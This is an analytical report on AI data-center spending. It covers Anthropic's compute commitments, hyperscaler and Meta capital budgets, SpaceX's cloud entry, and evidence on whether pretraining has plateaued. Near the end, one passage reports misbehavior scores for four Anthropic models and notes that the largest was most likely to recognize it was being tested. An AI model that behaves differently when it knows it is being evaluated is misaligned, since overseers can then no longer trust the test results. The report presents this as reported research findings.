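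### Anthropic's promises to its suppliers

Journalists who read Anthropic's filing arrived at very different totals for what it has promised to spend, because they counted different contracts.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases of cloud computing from its main partners |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 |
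| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus deals to lease chips |

Some published totals reach about $800 billion. One way to get there is to start with Forlini's upper figure and add $125.2 billion of equipment leases and the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX, for a total of $813 billion. If the $417 billion already includes the SpaceX contracts, this method counts them twice.

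The risk to Anthropic is best judged by the spending commitments it can't cancel. Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is in such take-or-pay commitments. Many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and its $10.8 billion backlog covers only about a fortieth of the $441 billion.

The contracts in Forlini's total last from one to 20 years, so the payments will be spread over many years. If Anthropic paid the $441 billion evenly over seven years, it would pay $63 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. To keep earning $1.70 for each dollar of compute, it would need $107 billion a year, which it could reach in about four months if sales kept growing at the third quarter's pace.

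If its revenue fell by half instead, Anthropic would be $29 billion short each year before paying staff and other costs. It has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could cover that gap for about four years. After that, its suppliers would have trouble getting paid, even though the orders in their backlogs were binding.

### How cheaper answers change the sums

Even rapid growth in use doesn't necessarily require more data centers. Alphabet reported that the cost of serving a request to its Gemini models fell 78% over 2025. Each request then cost 22% as much as before, so the total cost of serving customers was

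new total = old total × growth in use × 0.22.

The total rises only if use grows to more than about 4.5 times its earlier level (1/0.22). Alphabet would spend 56% less than before if use doubled, and 2.2 times as much if use grew tenfold.

Use of some services has grown faster than the cost of serving them has fallen. Amazon's Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, Bao reports. If Amazon's costs per token had fallen as quickly as Google's costs per request, its total cost would still have risen about 3.7 times. Microsoft got four times as much work out of the chips serving its Copilot assistant in the first half of 2026. The assistant's daily users rose more than fivefold over a year, according to Millward, so demand for it may also have grown faster than efficiency, although the two figures cover different periods.

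Price cuts alone probably wouldn't produce such growth. The preliminary estimate of the price elasticity of demand is just above one. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 78% price cut would increase use 5.3 times and total serving costs by only about 16%. Unless businesses respond to price much more strongly than estimated, most of Bedrock's growth must have come from new customers, new uses or better models.

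Cost is also an imperfect guide to how many chips a company needs, because computing itself gets cheaper. Suppose each request needs 60% less computing and each unit of computing costs 45% less. The cost of a request falls 78%, but the company needs more computing capacity once use exceeds 2.5 times its earlier level. Alphabet's figure can therefore be used to calculate how much use must grow before total serving costs rise, but the growth that would require new capacity could be a good deal smaller.

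### How far ahead to buy

Amodei argues against buying compute too far ahead of revenue because a developer that overestimates its growth can go bankrupt. His example assumed that revenue of $10 billion would grow tenfold for two years in a row, to $1 trillion. If it grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach $250 billion, and the developer couldn't pay for $1 trillion of compute even though its revenue had grown 25-fold.

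OpenAI, which had about a third more power capacity than Anthropic at the end of 2025, replies that Anthropic bought too little compute. This argument is stronger when serving customers is very profitable, because it can then make sense to order compute that will probably not be needed. If a dollar of compute serves customers who pay $2, it is worth ordering in advance when the developer is at least 50% likely to need it. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a dollar of compute brings in almost $7, so a 15% chance of needing it would be enough.

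That calculation assumes that a developer without enough compute loses the sale. If it can rent the missing capacity later for twice the price, running short costs it an extra dollar instead of the customer's whole payment. Ordering ahead then makes sense only if the developer is more likely than not to need the capacity. The calculation also uses averages, so it doesn't account for the risk that a company goes bankrupt before its better years.

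Events in early 2026 mostly supported OpenAI. Anthropic's sales grew much faster than it had planned, so it had to limit its customers' use of Claude and later rent short-term compute at a premium. If it paid double the normal price, its caution cost it about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, plus whatever business it turned away. A company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue could survive that. By comparison, the shortfall is $200 billion in Amodei's example of a developer that orders $1 trillion of compute and earns $800 billion.

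Cloud companies can build further ahead than developers because they can put off part of the decision. Hood told analysts in July that chips, the largest part of Microsoft's spending, have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened. It could also delay construction or install chips in stages. Nadella added that everyone was reading about 1873, when a financial panic followed a boom in American railroad building, and that he expected "ups and downs".

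Anthropic has less room to adjust now that it has made $441 billion in commitments it can't cancel. It told investors in its filing, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time." It is offering businesses lower prices if they sign multiyear contracts with a minimum spend, which would share some of the risk with its customers.

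## Comparing the spenders: cloud sellers, Meta and SpaceX

Amazon has the largest capital budget of the four hyperscalers but isn't one of the five AI developers with the most compute. Meta has no established cloud business, but it trains leading models and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. A company can therefore spend heavily without training a leading model, or without having cloud customers to protect.

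SpaceX differs from both the cloud sellers and Meta because it owns data centers that xAI built for its own models and now rents many of them to rivals. The table shows what each company would probably do if only one belief mattered. It defines the market-share belief narrowly, as building only to keep or win cloud customers.

| Company | Position | Scaling belief alone | Demand belief alone | Cloud share alone |
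| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Largest cloud; online shopping and advertising; sells other developers' models | Builds for tenants that train models | Builds heavily | Builds heavily |
| Microsoft | Second-largest cloud; office software and Copilot; relies largely on OpenAI's models | Builds for tenants that train models | Builds heavily | Builds heavily |
| Alphabet | Third-largest cloud; Google Search and YouTube; trains Gemini | Builds heavily | Builds heavily | Builds heavily |
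| Meta | No established cloud; social networks and advertising; trains Muse | Builds heavily | Builds enough for its own apps | Builds little |
| SpaceX | New cloud seller; owns X; trains Grok | Builds heavily | Builds little before it has tenants | Builds little before it has tenants |

Amazon and Microsoft train some models of their own. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) describes Amazon's Nova family and Microsoft's MAI-1-preview, and Microsoft planned to give some of its first Maia 200 chips to an in-house Superintelligence Team. But both companies earn far more from other developers' models, so larger training runs affect them mostly through cloud customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

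### How spending compares with market position

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives market shares from Synergy Research Group, which tracks what businesses spend on renting computing. The table lists these shares alongside each company's revenue and capex growth. Most of the capex growth rates come from Fitzgerald. Microsoft's is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other three companies' capex from the four-company total.

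| Company | Cloud share, third quarter 2025 | Cloud share, third quarter 2026 | Revenue growth | Capex growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 39% (AWS) | 118% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 48% (Azure) | About 30% |
| Alphabet | 13% | 16% | 103% (Google Cloud) | 114% |
| Meta | Not listed | Not listed | 26% (whole company) | 80% |

The figures don't show a link between losing cloud share and raising capex, which we would expect if companies built mainly to defend their share. Amazon lost three points of cloud share and more than doubled its capex, but Alphabet gained three points and raised its capex almost as fast. Meta, which has no cloud share to lose, raised its capex by 80%. Microsoft lost a point and raised its capex least of the four, partly because suppliers delivered capacity late. Four companies are too few to rule out a link, though, and Alphabet could be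 building to win customers rather than keep them.

Amazon's spending looks less extreme when compared with its expected growth. AWS alone spent $51.1 billion on capex in the quarter, a rate of about $204 billion a year and more than its $46.0 billion of quarterly revenue. The growth of 40% a year that Jassy expects would add about $74 billion to AWS's annual revenue, or about 36 cents a year for each dollar of capex.

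That is close to the top of the 19 to 37 cents that landlords get on five-year contracts. Amazon is therefore spending about as much as the demand belief would lead it to spend if Jassy's forecast is right. The comparison is rough because some capex replaces old equipment and new sites take time to earn revenue. The comparison also takes the forecast as given, and Jassy may expect some of that growth to come from customers who would otherwise choose a rival.

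By the same figures, cloud competition can explain at most roughly $122 billion, or 58%, of the four companies' capex in the third quarter. This estimate assumes that all of AWS's and Microsoft's capex went to the cloud, along with half of Alphabet's, in line with how Alphabet divides its machine-learning compute. The true figure is probably lower, since Microsoft keeps some capacity for its own applications and research. The remaining $88 billion includes all of Meta's spending, the chips Alphabet keeps for itself, and Amazon's warehouses, robots and satellites.

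### Why Meta builds without a cloud

Meta accounts for about 19% of the four companies' expected capex in 2026. Its third-quarter capex was 54% of its revenue, a larger share than at Alphabet, which has a large cloud business to defend. Alphabet's capex was about 41% of its revenue, based on the half-trillion-dollar annual revenue rate that Chittum reports.

Zuckerberg confirmed in July that Meta planned to enter the cloud market, according to Fortune (2026), which called the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google an "escape hatch" that Meta lacked. Meta already sells access to its Muse Spark model, but nearly all its revenue still comes from advertising. Synergy's list doesn't include Meta even among companies with about 1% of the cloud market, so Meta has no established share to defend.

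Better advertising could justify much of Meta's spending. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li credited several new models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions, such as purchases that follow an ad. Meta measured these increases itself, and a rise in conversions doesn't raise revenue by the same percentage.

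If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 on equipment and buildings that last eight years on average, depreciation would be $17.5 billion a year. Meta's advertising revenue is running at about $252 billion a year, so AI would have to raise it by about 7% to cover the depreciation, before electricity, staff and interest. That seems achievable, but a second year of equal spending would raise the required gain to about 14%, and a third to about 21%. Advertising can plausibly pay for a year or two of building at this pace, but it would have to keep improving to pay for a long boom.

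Li said Meta had trained a large model on recommendations data and seen "healthy scaling laws", meaning that the model improved predictably as Meta scaled up its training. Meta could therefore expect bigger training runs to pay off in advertising even if they stopped producing better chatbots. If so, advertising is a reason to bet on better models as well as on more demand.

Meta also has its own platforms to defend. Zuckerberg told analysts he thought billions of people would almost certainly have a personal AI agent working for them around the clock in five years. If a rival supplied those agents, people might spend less time in Meta's apps and see fewer ads. Meta launched its own agent, also named Muse, in August, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

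The share belief can explain Meta's spending because it covers rival platforms as well as rival clouds, but this breadth makes it harder to separate from the scaling belief. Zuckerberg said that today's agents take "a bunch of fiddling" and often break down over time, so they aren't much of a threat to Instagram yet. A company that builds now to defend itself against far better agents must expect AI to improve, although some of the improvement could come from better product design rather than larger models.

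Muse isn't profitable yet either. Meta told investors in October that Muse needed a lot of compute but that its cost efficiency should improve more than tenfold within a year. Usage would then have to grow by the same factor to keep the same chips busy. Meta has plenty of potential users, since 3.64 billion people use its apps each day.

Li came close to separating the beliefs. She said Meta's reach would let it offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", and that being on the frontier would open new markets for which Meta might need additional compute. On this account, demand justifies a base level of building and better models would justify more. Li didn't say how much building either would justify.

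Meta's plans fit that division. It aims to have as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, it is preparing buildings and networks but waiting to decide on servers until it has a better idea of what it needs. Like Microsoft, it could then buy fewer chips if demand or its own models fell short of expectations.

Meta's use of the compute it already has is better evidence of its beliefs than its plans are. Zuckerberg said outsiders were offering "a significant premium" over what Meta had paid for its compute, yet Meta was keeping most of it and renting more from other companies. He argued that "it would be foolish to basically just sell all of the compute" when Meta could earn more by building products on it. Meta must believe this, since it passed up an immediate profit. Zuckerberg said "a substantial amount" of the compute went to training models and the rest to products,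 which fits both the scaling and demand beliefs. Meta doesn't seem to be trying to win cloud customers, because it was turning potential customers away.

Meta is also raising outside money. It plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock to finance AI infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*). The full amount would equal about two thirds of its expected capex for 2026. Meta will also shift investment away from Reality Labs, its unprofitable virtual-reality business (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Selling new stock reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, so the plan suggests that Meta's managers take their reasons for building seriously, whatever those reasons are.

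Meta's capex may understate how much it is building. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. If partners pay the other 80%, about $33 billion spent on sites for Meta won't appear in its capex during construction.

### How SpaceX entered the cloud market

xAI had no cloud customers when it began building Colossus, so they can't have been the reason for building it. SpaceX now has 3% of the cloud market, largely from renting Colossus to Anthropic, and is the sixth-largest seller on Synergy's list.

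Synergy puts the market at $168 billion a quarter, which makes SpaceX's 3% share about $5 billion. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX was worth $3.75 billion a quarter, so Anthropic alone could account for about three quarters of that share. SpaceX's arrival in the rankings is better evidence of how badly Anthropic wanted chips than of a broad shift by businesses away from established clouds.

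The same data centers began as a bet on scaling and became a business that depends on demand. SpaceX could later increase its spending because it believes in scaling or because demand has grown, so its early construction is much better evidence that it believes in scaling than its current expansion is. Supplying a direct rival of Grok also suggests that SpaceX expects some of its compute to be worth at least as much rented out as used for its own research.

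### The evidence that cloud companies build for share

The leading cloud companies do have reason to worry about their market share. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at a combined 63% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. By the third quarter of 2026 their share was back to 61%, and SpaceX and Anthropic had entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2%.

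Amazon's sales grew quickly even as its share fell, because the whole market grew by 55% in a year. But a percentage point of share is now worth about $6.7 billion a year, twice as much as eight quarters earlier, because the market is larger. If Amazon had kept its 29% share, it would have sold about $5 billion more in the third quarter.

These shares are an imperfect measure of what customers prefer because, during a shortage, business may go to whichever company has chips to rent. AWS's customers had already booked nearly all its capacity, so Amazon's loss of share may mean only that Google added capacity faster. In that situation, a company would do the same thing whether it was building to fill orders or to regain share.

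Synergy's figures also leave out much of what AI developers earn. A 2% share is about $3.4 billion a quarter, a fifth of Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion.

A cloud company that loses an AI customer may also lose that customer's other business. In October Jassy described a "strong linkage between AI spend and growth in our revenue for core services", meaning ordinary computing, storage and networking. S&P Global found that Microsoft and Alphabet reported the same pattern. If AI brings in the other business, a cloud company could sensibly accept a poor return on AI chips to keep the whole account. But a growing customer would probably buy more of everything, so the pattern doesn't prove that its AI spending caused its other spending.

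Cloud sellers also sell models that compete with their own or their partners'. Google sells Claude, which competes with its own Gemini, and Microsoft sells Claude despite being a major investor in OpenAI. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). If that percentage held for the first nine months of 2026, these marketplaces brought Anthropic more than $13 billion in that period.

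If a company were sure its own model would win, it would have less reason to help a rival reach customers. Selling every leading model makes sense for a company that wants to keep its customers whichever developer is ahead. For example, a business that stores its data with Google can use Claude without moving anything to Amazon. Google keeps the account and may also earn money by renting Anthropic the chips that run Claude.

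A simpler explanation, based on the demand belief, is that customers want Claude and the clouds make money by selling it. An outsider could tell the two explanations apart only by knowing whether the clouds accept unusually low margins on these sales to keep customers. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each company's marketplace or how much it pays each one for compute.

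The cloud sellers have also bought stakes in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, Cape Fear Advisors calculates. Amazon holds nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment to use 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips helped make Trainium a business with billions of dollars in annual revenue, according to S&P Global.

If a cloud company invests in a developer and the developer spends the money on the cloud company's chips, the investment works somewhat like a discount for a large customer, which a company competing for market share might offer. But it doesn't guarantee the developer's loyalty. Anthropic made similar pledges to Google and Microsoft and later rented from SpaceX as well. Amazon holds nonvoting shares in Anthropic, so to keep its business Amazon has to rely on contracts, prices and the cost of moving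 software to different chips.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic fits the scaling belief at least as well as the share belief. If larger training runs keep producing more valuable models, Amazon can profit as an owner without training a leading model itself. Its gains of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic, were nearly twice the operating income of its entire business in the third quarter.

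Alphabet also has its share of search to protect. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and Chittum reports that investors feared AI was taking business from Google Search. Alphabet needs a lot of inference to answer searches with AI before its users turn to a rival's chatbot. That could be a reason to build data centers even if Alphabet, like Meta, had no cloud division.

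Competition for customers probably raises the budgets of all three cloud sellers, but no public evidence shows by how much. The marketplaces and investments are good evidence that these companies care about keeping customers, but weaker evidence that they build more data centers than they expect to fill. Such overbuilding would distinguish a bet on market share from a bet on more use.

### What executives tell investors

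Executives mostly describe their spending in terms that match what their company sells.

| Company | Stated purpose or expectation in 2026 | Closest belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Jassy calls AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and expects AWS to become a trillion-dollar business | Demand |
| Microsoft | Hood says that demand exceeds supply | Demand |
| Alphabet | Chief executive Sundar Pichai says Gemini improves Google Search, YouTube and other products | Demand |
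| Meta | Zuckerberg wants "personal superintelligence for everyone" and to be "a leading lab" | Scaling |
| SpaceX | Musk suggests that Anthropic may want another 10 gigawatts | Demand |
| Anthropic | Expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research | Scaling and share |

Fitzgerald counted how often the companies mentioned superintelligence when they reported results in October, and found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet. People at Alphabet may still believe in it, since the company owns Google DeepMind. But Alphabet can show investors its cloud division's orders. Meta has much less AI revenue outside advertising, so it has more reason to talk about what its models might become.

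An executive speaking to investors is also trying to support the share price. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October because earnings, total revenue and search growth all missed expectations, even though Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it reported strong growth at Azure. Reactions like these give executives good reason to talk about paying customers, even if they approved the spending because they expected better models.

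Executives' answers also depend on the questions they get. On Meta's July call, one analyst asked Zuckerberg which of the company's AI projects would first show investors a measurable return. Another asked why Meta was buying compute while others were offering to buy it from Meta. Zuckerberg's long list of possible products and his remarks about selling compute were partly answers to investors who wanted to know how they would get their money back. Those answers may be weak evidence of why Meta ordered the chips.

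The figures executives choose can be true but misleading. Jassy said that customers who use Rufus, Amazon's shopping agent, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, according to S&P Global. Part of the difference could be because people who are ready to buy are more likely to ask a shopping agent for help. The figure can't show how many extra sales Rufus caused or how many data centers those sales would justify.

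American companies can be sued for misleading investors, so false claims about orders or revenue are risky. But an executive with several honest reasons for a decision can choose which to emphasize. Executives also warn about underinvesting, a concern that fits all three beliefs.

Anthropic's statement about its rivals deserves a little more weight. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down AI's most serious dangers. Telling investors that the business depends on AI speeding up AI research doesn't help it sound normal. But companies fill these filings with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and some investors might want a share of the first company to automate its own research.

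If Anthropic is right about its rivals, it would have to keep spending on research as long as they kept making gains, even small ones.

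## Whether the spending makes sense if pretraining has stopped paying

People use "pretraining plateau" for several situations, and in most of them companies would still have good reasons to keep building data centers. Spending on the scale expected for 2027 would be hard to justify only if every kind of model progress stopped.

| What happens | What still needs compute | Does heavy spending make sense? |
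| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger pretraining runs stop improving a model's predictions | Customers, reinforcement learning, experiments | Yes, apart from the extra cost of sites built for record-sized runs |
| Larger runs improve predictions as expected, but the gain is worth less than it costs | Customers, reinforcement learning, cheaper ways to train | Yes, with money moving away from larger runs |
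| Pretraining stalls, but post-training and longer reasoning still pay | Reinforcement learning and longer answers, as well as customers | Yes, and possibly more than before |
| Models stop improving in every way | Customers | For many existing sites if prices hold, but not for budgets that keep growing |

### When better predictions cost too much

Developers score a model's predictions with a number called loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in a test set. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that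 always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how loss responds to compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found a power law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The exponent comes from models far smaller than today's, and researchers have since found better ways to use compute, so it is not a forecast. But it shows why a developer could sensibly give up on larger training runs even if they still improve the model, because each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

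Suppose a developer's last training run cost $100 million. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 11%, which the developer expects to add $3 billion of profit before training costs. A $1 billion run would cost $900 million more than the last one, so it would be well worth doing. A $10 billion run would cost another $9 billion and add the same $3 billion. The developer would be right to cancel it, even though it would improve the model's predictions exactly as the power law predicts. Halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much compute.

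The point at which larger training runs stop being worth their cost can change. If better chips and methods cut training costs by 90%, the $10 billion run would cost $1 billion and be worth doing. But larger models cost more to serve, and the developer pays that extra cost every time a customer asks a question.

A developer that stopped enlarging its training runs for this reason would still need nearly as many chips. Final training runs probably used only about 3% to 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the other uses would continue if those runs stayed the same size.

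### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

Something like this seemed to happen to OpenAI when it released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found the model disappointing, and it added to doubts inside AI companies about scaling. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

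Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations. But it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, or $200 million and $2 million in Epoch AI's illustration. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made it possible to get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving is a rough estimate and varies by task.

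OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But it would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training data, and competition from Anthropic and others left it little time.

OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose in 2025, even though the final training run for its main model shrank. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts that spending at $8.3 billion, about two thirds more than Epoch AI's estimate of about $5 billion for 2024. The hyperscalers' capital spending grew by more than 50% in both 2024 and 2025.

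So companies may spend heavily even when pretraining disappoints them. But they had ordered much of their 2025 capacity before GPT-4.5 came out, so the spending partly reflected earlier expectations. Developers also had a promising alternative in reasoning models. The episode gives little idea of what companies would do if pretraining disappointed them and they had nothing else to try.

### What the 2026 models show

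Outsiders could only guess at the state of pretraining until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use loss to set shared safety limits. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He argued that loss is a useful research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

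The table uses figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of both releases by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
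| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | No score |

OpenAI's pretraining improved little for a long period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 was the main exception. 机器之心's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used base models from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but the nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit it well.

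If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI released no model from a larger run for most of the flat period, so the period wasn't a series of larger runs that failed to improve prediction. When OpenAI did release one, GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 3%.

Loss has since fallen much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times.

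The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the method produced the shape of the curve. Models that divide text into tokens differently can also get different losses on the same text.

Anthropic used different data, so its figures make it less likely that the improvement is entirely an illusion. The loss of its released models fell 11% between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell another 15% by the release of Claude Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss 5% lower than that. Both companies' results are evidence against the view that pretraining has stopped improving prediction.

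### Whether larger runs deserve the credit

A developer can lower a model's loss with better data or methods as well as larger training runs. Raschka takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining hasn't plateaued but would still like to see them plotted against training compute. OpenAI hasn't published that chart.

OpenAI's loss fell 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the power law's 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's code and only compute had changed, that fall would have taken about 31 times as much compute. Better methods probably caused part of the fall, so the true increase in compute could be much smaller.

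Anthropic seems to have improved its models without enormous training runs. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ calculations, and often far less. The largest run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about five times that many. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ calculations in one run, though it would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

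The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The count may also miss some of the compute behind a model. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and that it isn't obvious whether the larger model's training should count too.

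OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its training run was the company's largest and used more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas, according to 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026). Epoch AI had forecast a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The forecast very probably held, although OpenAI hasn't published the number of calculations used in training. GPT-6 was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said were from the Grace Blackwell generation, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they match 250,000 H100s. In the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5 would have used 65,000 H100s for 120 days. If the chips were equally busy in both runs, GPT-6 would have passed that total in about a month, and the top of the ranges,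 100,000 chips for 165 days, in a little over two months.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so the model's success doesn't show how much the larger pretraining run contributed. The run does show that OpenAI was willing to try another large one after GPT-4.5. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has suggested that the next run might use 400,000 chips, though he has a financial interest because Nvidia would sell them.

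Models' capability scores haven't accelerated as much as the fall in loss. This may mean that better prediction is becoming less valuable, or that developers haven't yet done enough post-training to get the most from their new base models. Researchers haven't agreed on an explanation. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan wrote that loss usually puts a floor under what a model can do, but not a ceiling. On that view, a better base model raises the minimum capability a developer can expect but doesn't determine how much post-training can improve it.

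The 2026 figures make it unlikely that pretraining has stopped improving prediction. They don't show whether record-sized runs are worth their cost. OpenAI seems to think they are, but Anthropic has done very well with smaller ones.

If larger runs stopped helping, the biggest sites would have far more capacity than training runs of a fixed size could use. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs of GPT-4's size one site could complete in a month. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about seven a day. No developer needs that many new models of the same size, so the owner would have to fill the site with experiments or customers. It would also get less value from the fast connections it bought so that all the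 chips could work on one run.

### If post-training keeps paying

A developer can raise a model's capability score without better pretraining. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

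These gains were cheap at first because post-training was such a small part of the cost of training. In Epoch AI's illustration, tripling post-training spending from $2 million to $6 million adds only 2% to the cost of a $202 million run, but could help as much as tripling the $200 million spent on pretraining.

Post-training can't stay this cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training run would grow to $200 million in eight months, as much as the original pretraining cost. Tripling that would cost another $400 million. Developers would need much larger budgets to keep improving their models this way, which is a reason to build more data centers.

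Longer reasoning also requires more compute, because the model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. If the average response grows from 1,000 tokens to 5,000, the model has to generate at least five times as much text for the same number of requests. Customers who pay by the token also pay five times as much, if they think the better answers are worth it.

Post-training may need better base models to keep working, so developers may not be able to rely on it alone. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training teaches the model to use that knowledge. A developer that stopped improving its base models might therefore run out of useful things to teach them. Post-training also needs good tasks with reliable grading, and Epoch AI lists a shortage of these as a possible limit.

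Heavy reinforcement learning on a weak base model may also make the model less reliable. Anthropic gave four recent models similar post-training and scored them for misbehavior, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable was also the most likely to recognize that it was taking a test. If the pattern is real, businesses might be slower to trust agents built on old base models, which would reduce demand.

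None of these problems stopped progress in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI got most of its gains from post-training. As long as post-training keeps improving models, a company has little reason to cut its data-center budget because pretraining has stalled, and it might even need a larger one.

### What a one-gigawatt site has to earn

If models stopped improving altogether, the owner of a data center would have to recover its spending from customers using existing models. A simple calculation shows how much those customers would have to pay.

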